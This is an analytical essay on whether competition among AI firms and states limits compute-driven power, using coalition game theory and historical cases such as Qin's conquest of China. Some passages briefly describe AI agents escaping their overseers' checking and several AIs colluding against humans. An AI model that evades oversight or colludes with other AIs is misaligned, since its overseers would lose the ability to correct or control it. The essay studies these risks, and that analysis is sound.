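# Does competition between rival firms and states keep compute-driven power in check?

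## What it means for rivals to check each other's power

Compute-driven power is the ability to get one's way by owning or controlling large amounts of computing hardware and the artificial intelligence (AI) run on it. "Compute" is shorthand for that hardware and the calculations it carries out. A company or state with a lot of compute can use AI for research, business or weapons, and some writers on AI policy fear that one could come to dominate the rest this way. A common reply is that other companies and states have similar tools and good reason to use them against any that tries to dominate them.

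The idea that rivals can check each other's power is much older than AI. European statesmen applied it to kings and armies for centuries as the balance of power, and the framers of the US constitution built a version of it into their government as checks and balances. Whether it applies to AI depends on how compute turns into power and on what the rivals are supposed to limit.

### From chips to power

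AI developers use compute first to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well, and then to run it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that training with more compute has consistently produced more sophisticated capabilities. A firm with ten times the chips can also run roughly ten times as many copies of the same model, each supplying a kind of labour, such as programming, analysis or design. An hour that one user spends on a chip is unavailable to anyone else, and outsiders can count chips, which is much harder to do with talent. Compute is therefore a useful measure of AI strength. It is imperfect because once a developer publishes a model's trained numbers, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and its use can spread without any single owner holding much compute.

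Some of the labour AI does goes into developing and running AI. Sarah Friar, the finance chief of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. People still set the research priorities and judged the results. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), one of the company's models also helped rewrite the software that serves customers, which cut the cost of serving them by 20 per cent. The same chips can then do more paid work.

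The rest of the labour earns money, and the money buys more chips. Friar gave figures for this loop in an earlier post, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, and its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar takes this to mean that revenue tracks compute. The figures don't show which one drives the other, and OpenAI has reason to favour this reading because it depends on investors. But critics of the industry describe the same loop. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), better models attract customers whose payments finance the next generation of infrastructure, and the high fixed costs favour firms that can pay up front or reserve scarce capacity years ahead.

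AI companies can buy influence as other rich companies do, and their technology gives them further influence. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that an AI company in a dispute over taxes or content rules could cut a weaker state off from its models. Such companies could also set technical standards before any regulator does, and they understand their systems better than the officials who oversee them. Armies have also begun to rely on them. Segal recalls that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk in a quarrel over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Claude was supporting American operations in Iran. It is hard to tell from that episode whether the company or the government had more power over the other.

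*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a more distant prospect, in which armies and police forces are made up of drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty. Rulers would then no longer need soldiers who are willing to fire, as they have so far.

A state's power also depends on who can cut off its compute. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measuring a nation's AI power by its total compute and the number of leading models it can field, and separately measuring what fraction of each comes from sources the nation controls. A country that rents its compute abroad may have high totals but lose most of that power if the supplier withdraws.

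### Three claims that travel together

"Competition keeps power in check" can mean any of the following:

- Rivalry puts a cap on share: it limits how large a part of all power one actor can hold.
- Rivalry puts a cap on the total: it limits how much power all the rivals together build up.
- Rivalry preserves human control: people go on directing the AI systems and can correct or stop them.

Rivals can cap each other's share of power without limiting their combined power. In an invented example, two firms have one unit of compute-driven power each, and everybody else (voters, courts, armies, other businesses) has ten units of power of one kind or another. Each firm matches the other's every expansion. Some years later, each firm has a hundred units and everybody else still has ten. Neither firm ever pulled ahead of the other and neither holds more than half of all power, so the rivalry did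 cap each one's share. Yet the firms' combined power rose from 2 units to 200, and everybody else's share fell from 83 per cent to under 5. The matching did nothing to limit the firms' combined power and may well have increased it.

Even the success on shares is limited, because each firm's share of the total rose from about 8 per cent to nearly 48. Equality between two dominant firms keeps each from holding more than half, but that offers little reassurance to everyone else.

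Suppose each firm started with a hundred employees checking the work of a hundred AI agents, and the same hundred employees now check ten thousand agents. If the checking breaks down at both firms and the agents start to pursue goals that nobody at either firm chose, the split between the firms is still fifty-fifty. The larger number of agents doesn't make this loss of control inevitable, but the equality of the firms does nothing to prevent it.

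It is also possible to limit the total without limiting any one actor's share. A single international agency with a monopoly on large data centres could hold the total down because it had no rival to keep up with, but there would be no cap on its share.

The term "human control" also doesn't specify which humans are in control. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. He prefers the second, though OpenAI could be one of those companies. Humans are in charge in both futures. For example, two evenly matched firms with perfectly obedient AI would keep humans in control, but power would still be held by the handful of companies that Altman hopes to avoid.

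### Feedback, balancing and equilibrium

Positive feedback, which isn't necessarily good, amplifies a change, while negative feedback counteracts it, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm. Compute generates revenue that buys more compute, which is positive feedback. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that an early lead in AI could also speed up progress in other technologies.

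But self-reinforcing growth does not necessarily widen a relative lead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of one economy that is eight times the size of another. If both grow at the same percentage rate, that ratio stays the same. The larger economy extends its lead only if it grows at a higher percentage rate.

Negative feedback can come from physical limits. In the model that Clancy and Naugle describe, more chips require more electricity, water and skilled staff, new capacity arrives only after a delay, and growth flattens into an S-shaped curve. Supplies from abroad can postpone the flattening but do not prevent it. Such limits slow anyone who reaches them, whether or not they are in the lead. People who hope rivalry will check power are counting on a different kind of negative feedback, in which the lead itself provokes resistance.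 In the same model, the threat from an adversary leads a state both to degrade the adversary's resources and to lift the limits on its own resources.

Scholars of international relations call this resistance "balancing". A state can balance by building up its own strength or by allying with others against the leader, as when a country pools its chips with its neighbours to avoid depending on the strongest AI power. A state can also "bandwagon", or side with the leader, perhaps for protection, for a share of the gains, or because it is weak and sees no other choice. For example, it might sign up for the leading power's models and data centres in return for its favour. Balancing shrinks the lead and bandwagoning adds to it, so the amount of negative feedback depends on which of the two bystanders choose.

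In game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, a coalition is a group of players that act together and pool their resources. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

An equilibrium can be stable and still bad for everyone in it. In an example with invented payoffs, two states each choose whether to build powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 1. Each state does better by building, whatever the other does (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so the only Nash equilibrium is that both build, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

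It also depends on the payoffs. If the lone builder's prize drops from 4 to 2, for example because AI built in haste may escape its maker's control, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium as well. Much of the dispute over AI races is about which of these games the world is in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for instance, argues that it is better overall if neither side races and that holding back is a viable choice. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level.) A Nash equilibrium also only rules out gains from one player changing strategy alone, so it leaves out what a coalition could gain by changing strategy together.

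### How much of a lead is too much

Rivals are supposed to prevent any one actor from gaining what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supplied the term, defined it in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* as technological and other advantages great enough for an actor to "achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes permanence explicit by defining it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely.

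Under either wording, the advantage is relative to the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may require much more power than destroying it. So no fixed share of resources is the threshold for a decisive advantage. An actor with 40 per cent might have one if the others were divided and poorly defended, while an actor with 70 per cent might not if weaker states could still answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

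*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes two guarantees. The first is that AI will leave the balance of power among major states roughly as it was. The second is that one state's AI will not threaten the sovereignty of others, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents, even if the balance shifts. A weaker state that could trust the second guarantee would not need to ask for the first.

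### The hope and its critics

Optimists expect rivals with similar tools to stop each other from dominating. In *Two AI futures to choose from*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that a world where almost everyone has access to powerful AI would be safer than one with a single supreme AI, because it would have distributed checks and balances. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* expects a similar benefit from having a variety of AIs, according to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022). *A Dark Forest of ASIs* suggests that AIs could deter each other, since a superintelligent AI bent on domination would probably recognise that others would oppose it and might destroy it. For states, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a counterpart to nuclear deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. As *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes it, each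 side's data centres are open to attack, which could deter either side from seeking dominance alone.

Some critics think the leader may get too far ahead for anyone to stop it. Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could turn into a vast gap in capability. Forethought concludes more cautiously that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading to rivals.

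Other critics, including Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the race itself is dangerous. In an essay for Convergence Analysis, Mateusz describes the worry that racing states cut corners on safety and that each has a motive to strike before the other finishes. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) raises the concern that competition among many AIs gradually favours those that spend the least effort on human interests. It also argues that having many AIs has an advantage, since people could learn from a failure with one and try again with the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, objects that several powerful AIs might cooperate so well that humans would in effect face a single one.

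These criticisms call for opposite remedies. Someone who fears a runaway leader wants the rivals kept close together, and Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level of capability. But Cotra adds that a tighter race leaves each company less slack to make its systems safe.

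## How weaker rivals can combine to stop a leader

Keeping rivals close behind a leader helps only if they would act against the leader. Each may be too weak to do so alone, but together they may be stronger. In the 1980s, several political scientists worked out mathematically when countries in that position would combine. They were thinking of armies and territory, but the resource in their models is abstract and could equally represent compute-driven power. Their results are mostly about the cap on share and don't cover human control.

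### The balance-of-power game

Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, imagined a handful of countries with no authority above them. Each country holds some of a single resource, which countries both want and fight with. The total, R, stays fixed. Any group that holds more than R/2 can defeat everyone else and divide up what they had. A group with exactly half can neither defeat the others nor be defeated by them.

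Countries want as much as they can get, but they put survival first. Before joining a coalition, a country works out what its partners could do to it afterwards. So no country will help another get more than half of R, because that partner would then be predominant and could take everything. A leader that needs allies therefore can't recruit them for a war that would make it predominant.

In this game, a threat is a coalition's proposal to divide the resources in a new way, so that its members gain and somebody outside loses. The coalition must be big enough to carry it out. The victim can reply with a counterthreat, which is a different division backed by a different coalition. To stop the attack, the victim must win over enough of the attackers by offering them at least as much as they would get from the attack. A counterthreat is viable if nobody can answer it with a further offer that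 destroys the victim.

Whether a victim has a viable counterthreat depends on whether any coalition needs it to win. Niou and Ordeshook call a country essential if at least one coalition wins with it and would not win without it. In an invented example, four countries have 100, 90, 80 and 30 units, so a coalition needs more than 150 of the 300 units to win. Any two of the larger countries have at least 170 together, but none of them has more than 130 when joined only by the smallest. The smallest country is therefore inessential. If two of the others agree to split its 30 units, it has nothing to offer that would change their minds.

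If the smallest country still has 30 units but the other three now have 130, 100 and 40, the largest and smallest can win together with 160, though neither can win alone. The leader's growth has made the smallest country essential, even though its own units haven't changed.

The central theorem is that no country faces elimination if and only if every country is essential, meaning that some coalition would fail without it. That gives an essential country something to bargain with. An inessential country can't save itself, because any coalition that might protect it would do just as well without it, and the coalition's members gain more by sharing in the spoils.

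Niou and Ordeshook use "system stability" to mean that every country survives. This is only modest safety, because a country can survive and still lose most of its resources. They distinguish it from resource stability, in which no country can take any of another's resources.

### Buying safety from the leader

An example with five countries shows the difference. Country A has 120 units, B and C have 50 each, and D and E have 40 each, for a total of 300 again. A can win with any one partner, since even D or E would bring its total to 160. The other four have 180 together, but they need every member to win, because losing D or E would leave them with 140 and losing B or C would leave them with 130. All five countries are therefore essential.

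Suppose A and B threaten E. They propose to take its 40 units and give 30 to A and 10 to B. That would bring A to 150, exactly half, which is as far as B can safely let it go. E can answer by handing 30 units to A straight away. A then has everything it could have won by fighting, so it has no reason to fight, and E survives with 10 units. (B or C could buy safety at the same price and would keep 20.)

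The countries now have 150, 50, 50, 40 and 10, and nothing further happens. The four smaller countries also have 150 between them, so they can't defeat A. A could defeat any of them with a partner's help, but a partner that let A gain even one more unit would make A predominant. A could agree to fight and leave all the spoils to its partner, but it would gain nothing.

In this strange sort of balancing, the weakest country protects itself by giving resources to the strongest, whose share rises from 40 to 50 per cent. The leader's share is still capped, but at half of all resources. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) likewise describes the later version of the model as stable only if one country controls exactly half of the resources.

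E's escape also depends on paying A before B can respond, as Wagner (1986) pointed out in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*. Wagner studied a similar game without such payments, and credited Niou and Robert Powell with noticing, independently of each other, that a victim would prefer to pay. But if B hears of the offer in time, it can make E a better one, and B and E would both rather join against A than let A collect the payment.

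In Wagner's own game, an attacker absorbs its victim's resources gradually, and countries need time to turn their forces on a new target. When two allies attack a victim, it resists one of them while the other gains unopposed. The ally facing resistance has to turn on the other before it grows too strong, which leaves the victim with whatever resources it still has. How much it keeps depends on how fast an attacker can absorb resources compared with how fast the others can change targets. On this account, victims survive partly because allies can't stop each other from grabbing too much. Wagner suggests the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany as a possible example.

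Wagner found that systems of two to five actors can be stable when one actor's gain is always another's loss, and that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number. If none of the three is predominant, any two can beat the third, so all three are essential however power is divided among them. He also found that the more stable of the peaceful distributions are unequal, which counts against the assumption that the safest arrangement of AI powers is several of the same size.

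The 1986 model used cooperative game theory, which assumes that a coalition can carry out what it agrees. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) rebuilt the model as a sequence of separate moves with no outside body to enforce promises, and showed that every country can still keep its sovereignty. They conclude only that there is "at least one world" in which anarchy is stable, and in the working version, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, they compare that world to the frictionless planes of elementary physics.

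### When the resources grow

Assuming a fixed total fits compute poorly, because AI developers use compute to earn money for more of it. In *Preventive War and the Balance of Power* (1987), Niou and Ordeshook let resources grow between two periods. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) then included growth in a book-length theory that also covers preventive war, the costs of war and geography.

One example of the two-period game has four countries. North starts with 120 units, East with 80, South with 60 and West with 40. All four are essential because North needs only one partner to hold more than half of the total, and the other three can beat North only if they all combine.

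A country's first 40 units do not grow. We can think of them as what the country needs just to keep running. Each unit above 40 adds g more units by the second period, and g is the same for every country. A country that starts with r units therefore ends with r + g(r − 40). The table gives the results for growth rates of 3 and 4, and for a case in which East takes 2 units from North before any growth.

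| | First period | Second period, g = 3 | Second period, g = 4 | Second period, g = 4, after East takes 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 360 | 440 | 430 |
| East | 80 | 200 | 240 | 250 |
| South | 60 | 120 | 140 | 140 |
| West | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 300 | 720 | 860 | 860 |
| North's share | 40% | 50% | 51.2% | 50% |

At a growth rate, g, of 4, North ends with 440 units and its three rivals with a combined 420. North is now predominant, even though every country had the same growth rate. North ends with 120 + 80g units. The other three start with 180 units, of which only 60 are above their running costs, so they end with 180 + 60g. North has more than its rivals combined when 20g is greater than 60, so g must be greater than 3.

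In Forethought's example, two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same ratio of sizes. That is still true, but it doesn't apply here because North, East and West have equal growth rates only on their surplus. Measured on everything they own, North grows to 3.7 times its starting size, East grows to 3 times, and West doesn't grow.

The leader's advantage comes from the running costs, which North pays once and its rivals pay three times. If East, South and West were one country with 180 units, they would have a surplus of 140 against North's 80, and North could not overtake them at any growth rate. AI has similar costs, because three laboratories that each train their own leading model pay for three training runs, while a leader with as much compute as the three combined pays for one.

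Niou and Ordeshook nevertheless proved that no country becomes predominant if the system starts out stable. East, South and West can foresee that North will overtake them, and they can act in the first period, when together they still have 180 units to North's 120.

When g is 4, each unit the weaker rivals take from North in the first period leaves North with 5 fewer units in the second and gives them 5 more, so taking 2 units is enough to hold North to exactly half. If they wait until the second period, they would have to take 10 units to get the same result, and they can no longer force North to give up any. Growth alone does not hold North back, and the theorem depends entirely on the rivals acting in the first period.

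The theorem also doesn't determine who loses units. East and South can join North in dividing up West instead of restraining North. Suppose North takes 10 of West's 40 units and East and South take 15 each. West's units were all going on running costs, and if the new owners can do without those costs, the units start to grow. North ends with 490, East with 315 and South with 215. The total is 1,020, so North stays below half. East and South both end with far more than if they had reduced North by 2 units. West can try to make them a better offer by helping them take much more from North, which has more units to take, but nothing guarantees that they will accept.

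Growth also prevents West from saving itself as E did. If West hands North 30 units, North has exactly half, as before. But North's surplus is now 110, while East and South have a combined surplus of 60 and West has none, so at any positive growth rate North will be predominant in the next period. West can foresee that the transfer would keep it safe for only one period.

The others cap North's share whichever way they act. The total rises from 300 to 860 in one case and to 1,020 in the other, so the balancing has not limited the total, and the attack on the weakest has raised it.

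### What the result depends on

Horowitz (2001), in *The Balance of Power*, derived an even stronger guarantee from similar idealisations. If every threatened country can serve as a crucial partner in deterring any threat, the members of minimum winning coalitions lose no resources at all. Horowitz also listed what might make the mechanism fail in practice: uncertainty among leaders who like risk, reluctance to fight, technology that favours the attacker, economic growth, and alliances that are slow to form or change. Several of these correspond to assumptions in Niou and Ordeshook's game.

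In that game, everyone knows how much everyone else has. Near the threshold, small counting errors matter. If g is 3 and North has 121 units when its rivals have counted 120, North ends with 364 to their 360, when they had expected an even match. Compute is easier to measure than most resources because outsiders can count chips, but a count accurate to within 1 per cent is hard to achieve.

The rivals also have to foresee the growth. Suppose East, South and West believe that g is 2.5. They expect to have 330 units between them against North's 320, so they see no reason to fight. If g is really 4, they find out too late to stop North. For AI this may be the weakest part of the argument, because g stands for how well a leader can turn its present compute into more compute and better AI. The leader probably knows more about that than its rivals do, but even it may not know much.

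*More Dangerous Than Dyads* (Gallop, 2016) found that war among three states can be an equilibrium even when none of them hides anything and all of them can be trusted to keep a deal. Much of the theory of war starts from the idea that two states in that position can always find a deal they both prefer to fighting. With more than two rivals, perfect information may not prevent a fight over which of them gives way.

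In Niou and Ordeshook's model, the larger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn assumed instead that a side's chance of winning rises with its relative strength, and their results are much less comforting. They were modelling juntas, where the losers drop out for good and the survivors of one fight can attack each other. Suppose three actors hold 20, 35 and 45 per cent of all power, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its strength. The two weaker actors together would beat the strongest about 60 per cent of the time. But the weakest would then have to fight its former partner, with a 25 per cent chance of winning. Its chance of winning both fights is 15 per cent, which is worse than the 20 per cent share of power it has in peace. It therefore refuses to join, even though the middle actor wants to attack.

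If the leader attacks the middle actor anyway, the weakest does better by staying out of the fight. It then has a nearly 20 per cent chance of being the last one left, compared with 15 per cent if it helps defend the middle actor. The leader has a 52 per cent chance of beating both in turn, which is more than its 45 per cent share in peace, so under these rules it has a motive to attack.

Some of Polborn and Polborn's results are more favorable to the balancing view. In their model, when two actors fight and outcomes depend at least somewhat strongly on strength, the third does best by joining the weaker or staying out. Bandwagoning with the stronger is a mistake because, if they win, the third must then fight the stronger actor. They also agree with Wagner that equal power does not secure peace. When the three are nearly equal, any two gain by agreeing to attack the other, and a stable peace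 requires substantial differences in power among all three.

It also matters whether resources can be transferred in exact amounts. E saved itself by giving A exactly 30 units. If countries could transfer resources only in blocks of 40, E would have had to give 40, leaving A with 160 and making it predominant. Compute is fairly divisible, since an owner can rent it out by the hour. Experienced engineers and customers' trust are much harder to transfer in exact amounts, and a firm that hands over its model's trained weights still has its own copy.

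The spoils must also be transferable, or the weaker rivals may not dare to remove the leader. Polborn and Polborn describe an example from an earlier model by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, in which winners remove the losers but can't divide their power as they like. Four members of a junta have 20, 11, 7 and 3 units of power. The three weaker members have 21 together, so they could remove the leader. But the member with 11 would then be stronger than the other two combined and could remove them too. Those two know this, so they leave the leader alone. None of the three will join the leader against another member either, since removing any one of them would make the leader stronger than everyone left.

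If the three could divide the leader's 20 units freely, they could agree to end up with, say, 15, 14 and 12. Nobody would then have more than half, so the attack would be safe for all of them. Without that option, and with these numbers, the member with 11 can't reassure its partners by destroying some of its own power first. It would have to give up at least 1 unit to be no stronger than the other two combined, and the three would then no longer have more power than the leader. A later extension of the model explores the possibility of members destroying their own power.

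The mistrust that stops a leader from recruiting allies can also stop its rivals from attacking it. The junta is stable, and its leader keeps 49 per cent of the power. Whether rivalry has kept power in check here depends on whether the aim was to prevent complete domination or to reduce the leader's lead.

A coalition must hold together long enough to stop the leader, but Wagner argues that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make a system less stable. If two attackers could bind themselves to divide the spoils fairly, they would have no reason to fear each other's gains and wouldn't have the quarrel that might have saved their victim. For AI, a treaty or contract that makes promises easier to keep could therefore help rivals restrain a leader, or it could help the two strongest divide everything between them.

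### Letting others do the work

In the simplest version of the game, joining a coalition involves no expense or risk, and the winners share the spoils. In practice, resisting a leader costs money and risks retaliation, while much of the benefit goes to everyone the leader might have dominated. A country that stops selling chips to the leader loses the sales, but its action makes all of the leader's other rivals safer. Each rival would therefore prefer that somebody else act, which economists call the free-rider problem.

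In a hypothetical case, three rivals each gain 10 if the leader is stopped, and each loses 4 if it takes part. Stopping the leader takes at least two of them. If two act, they net 6 each, while the third gets the full 10. If all three plan to act, each would therefore do better to drop out and leave it to the other two. If none act, they all get nothing, but a rival acting alone would lose 4 without stopping the leader, so none has a reason to start. It is a Nash equilibrium for exactly two rivals to act, and also for none to act.

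If stopping the leader instead takes all three rivals, one that drops out loses the 10 along with everybody else, so none can gain by free riding. All three act if each expects the others to. They may still fail to act if each expects the others to hold back, but an open agreement might solve that problem of trust and communication. If two rivals are enough, an agreement would also have to settle who gets to stay out.

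This is close to the idea of an essential country, but Niou and Ordeshook require a coalition to have more than half of the total, so a bystander in effect counts against the coalition. If bystanders really stay out, East and South can beat North without West, by 140 units to 120. West can therefore wait for the others to deal with North, even though it is essential by Niou and Ordeshook's definition.

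Standing aside can also be a way to win, as in the fight between the actors with 35 and 45 per cent. Polborn and Polborn mention that Mark Antony stood aside in 36 BC when Octavian, his partner in ruling Rome, removed their colleague Lepidus. Octavian then turned on Antony and won. In their model, a sufficiently weak third party always does better to stay out of a fight between two strong ones, even though the winner will attack it next, which suggests that Antony's decision need not have been foolish.

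Free riding becomes less tempting as the leader grows. Suppose North has 150 units and the others still have 80, 60 and 40. Their combined 180 units are enough to win, but without West's 40 they have only 140, so West can no longer rely on the others to stop North. But North then needs to persuade only one of the three to stay out.

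## How often balances of power among states have lasted

The coalition models show that weaker rivals can stop a leader when certain assumptions hold, and scholars of international relations have long tended to think that real states usually do so. Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that no authority stands above states, so each has to look after its own survival, and in doing so they tend to create balances of power. He added that "a balance, once disrupted, will be restored in one way or another". Jack Levy, another political scientist, argued more specifically that states that want to expand either hold back because they expect a coalition to block them, or lose to a coalition that forms against them.

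Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) quotes Waltz's claim that "success leads to failure" because too much power in one place provokes opposition. If that is right, hegemony, in which one state dominates most of the others, should not form where several states compete.

The claim is that power stays divided among states and that balancing is the cause. Power might stay divided for another reason, for example because every would-be conqueror runs out of money. States might also balance against a conqueror as hard as they can and still lose.

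### Eight cases from outside modern Europe

Scholars developed balance of power theory mostly to explain modern Europe, so its fit there is weak evidence that it holds elsewhere. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) therefore collects eight case studies from other places and periods, covering more than 2,000 years in total. The contributors also published a joint article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007). The cases are Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after Columbus, East Asia from 1300 to 1900, and Rome, which gets two chapters.

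The editors counted a system as balanced if it had at least two leading powers, and as hierarchical if one state had achieved political and military domination over most of it. They counted a state as balancing only if it was trying to check the power that might come to dominate the whole system. A state that allied with that power against a local enemy was bandwagoning, even if it feared the local enemy more.

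They looked at how states behaved as well as at outcomes, because "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony" and a test of outcomes alone would have refuted the theory at once. Looking at behaviour let them ask whether states had at least tried to balance and been overwhelmed.

The history of Assyria shows how states could stop trying to balance a stronger power. In 853 BCE a coalition that included Damascus and Israel fought the Assyrian king at Qarqar, in what is now Syria, and kept its independence for a time. About 120 years later, Damascus and Israel attacked their small neighbour Judah. According to the Second Book of Kings, Judah's king sent silver and gold to Assyria and asked for help. Assyria conquered Damascus and then Israel, and Judah became its vassal. Judah had good reason to fear the neighbours attacking it more than a distant empire, but its appeal to Assyria helped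 to remove two of the states that might have held Assyria back.

Several smaller Greek states, among them Rhodes and Pergamum, made a similar choice around 200 BCE when they appealed to Rome for help against an expanding Macedon. Rome defeated Macedon, and by 146 BCE it dominated Greece. By balancing against Macedon, the smaller states had helped a larger threat to grow. Kaufman and colleagues describe a general pattern in which states may side with a stronger but more distant power against a weaker one nearby, because distance makes a power less frightening.

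Some leading states did reach a limit to their expansion. Persia never conquered mainland Greece, and Richard Little, in his chapter on Persia, found that the sea between them was an important barrier. But water did not always protect states. Rome later used the whole Mediterranean as a transport route, and the editors found no consistent effect of geography across their cases.

This book uses the word "hegemony" broadly. Ming China was a kind of overlord to Korea and Vietnam, which kept their own rulers. Even the Roman Empire, the standard example of one state dominating a system, never subdued the Parthian Empire on its eastern border. The Babylonians and Medes took Assyria's capital in 612 BCE. None of these powers had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. The cases are therefore strong evidence that rivalry often fails to limit one actor's share of power, but much weaker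 evidence that one actor can end up with all of it.

In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), Nexon reviewed four books and concluded that they give strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics. In a blog post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), Nexon allowed that a weak version of the theory might survive, in which states still feel pressure to balance but we cannot infer that a balance will result. This is a large concession, because anyone relying on rivalry to contain a leader needs a balance to form.

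### How Qin conquered its rivals

One of the contributors, Victoria Tin-bor Hui, had already compared a balance that collapsed, in China between 656 and 221 BCE, with one that held, in Europe between 1495 and 1815 (*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, 2004). Both regions had many independent states that fought constantly, exchanged envoys and made alliances. The state of Qin eventually conquered all the others in China, but no state did the same in Europe.

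Hui begins with two checks on any conqueror. Other states may balance against it, and expansion becomes harder as it continues. An army loses strength as it moves away from home, and a conquered population has to be governed and may rebel, so at some point taking and holding another province uses more resources than the province provides. Waltz and others treat these checks as more or less beyond anyone's control. Hui argues that a conqueror can overcome them by dividing its opponents, by deceiving and terrorising them, and, most importantly, by reforming its own government to draw more soldiers and taxes from its people.

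The checks worked in China for about three centuries. The state of Qi led an alliance that stopped Chu in 656 BCE, and Jin stopped Chu again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 but overextended itself, and its neighbour Yue conquered Wu in 473. When Wei attacked Zhao and later Han in the mid-fourth century, Qi intervened and defeated Wei both times. China's record of failed conquerors was nearly as long in 356 BCE as Europe's was in 1815.

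Qin began its reforms that year. It had been weaker than the other great powers. It borrowed most of its measures from them, especially Wei, but applied them more thoroughly. It replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit and built an administration that reached down to individual households. It gave land to all registered men and taxed most of what they produced beyond subsistence. It also conscripted them, rewarded soldiers for victories with land and servants, and punished deserters with torture and death.

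By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers before the reforms, or 7 per cent. From 356 BCE onwards it started 51 of 95, or 54 per cent, and won 47 of the wars it started. Alliances responded to those 51 wars only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat Qin but did not stop its rise.

Meanwhile, the other six powers attacked one another in 27 of the same 95 wars, and Hui notes that the true number is higher because the count leaves out wars between states that were no longer great powers. Qin often attacked a state while it was busy with another enemy. The six were greedy, but they also had trouble telling which state to fear. Qi was the strongest state for half a century after 341 BCE, and Qin encouraged the others to combine against it. They crushed Qi in 284 BCE. Hui argues that Qin became the unmistakable threat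 only after that, and by then most of the states that might have resisted it were badly weakened.

Qin also broke up alliances by deceit. In 312 BCE, when Chu and Qi were allies and each was stronger than Qin, Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. Chu agreed but received only 6 *li*. Chu's king was furious and attacked Qin twice, but he lost badly and had to give up land. Qi did not intervene.

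By 257 BCE Qin held about half of the territory, and Hui judges that the other six states combined could no longer match it, which in the simplest coalition models would have ended the contest. In 247 BCE an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, still drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials at Wei's court to spread the rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no effective alliance against Qin formed again. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only at that point. Apparently a coalition could still win after the leader had passed the halfway mark, but it needed a unified command.

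It is harder to explain why no other state copied Qin's reforms in time. All of them had tried parts of the same programme. Zhao built an effective independent cavalry, but used it to take land from weaker neighbours. By the time the danger was plain, most of the others had lost too much to rebuild, because Qin had killed defeated soldiers in great numbers as well as taking territory. Qin conquered the six other states one by one between 230 and 221 BCE.

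### Why nobody conquered Europe

Hui argues that balancing only partly explains why Europe stayed divided. For much of the period, its most ambitious rulers were also bad at conquest. The kings of France and the Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Spain, Austria and other lands, did not build administrations that could conscript and tax their own subjects. Instead they hired mercenaries, who were expensive and mutinied when their pay was late. They borrowed heavily from lenders who demanded years of future tax revenue as security, and they sold public offices to men who used them to enrich themselves. Both sides were often close to bankruptcy, and neither could defeat the other decisively.

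A long balance of power is therefore not necessarily evidence that balancing works. Two exhausted rivals can limit each other's share of power for a century, until some state finds a better way to raise an army.

Revolutionary France found one. It introduced conscription, reformed taxation and promoted officers on merit, much as Qin had done, and under Napoleon it came close to dominating the continent. Hui's explanation of why Napoleon failed where Qin had succeeded comes down to a handful of differences:

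| | Qin | Napoleonic France |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of its reforms | Older methods, applied more thoroughly | Mostly new, and alarming to its neighbours |
| When its rivals recognised the threat | After most of them had been badly weakened | While several could still fight |
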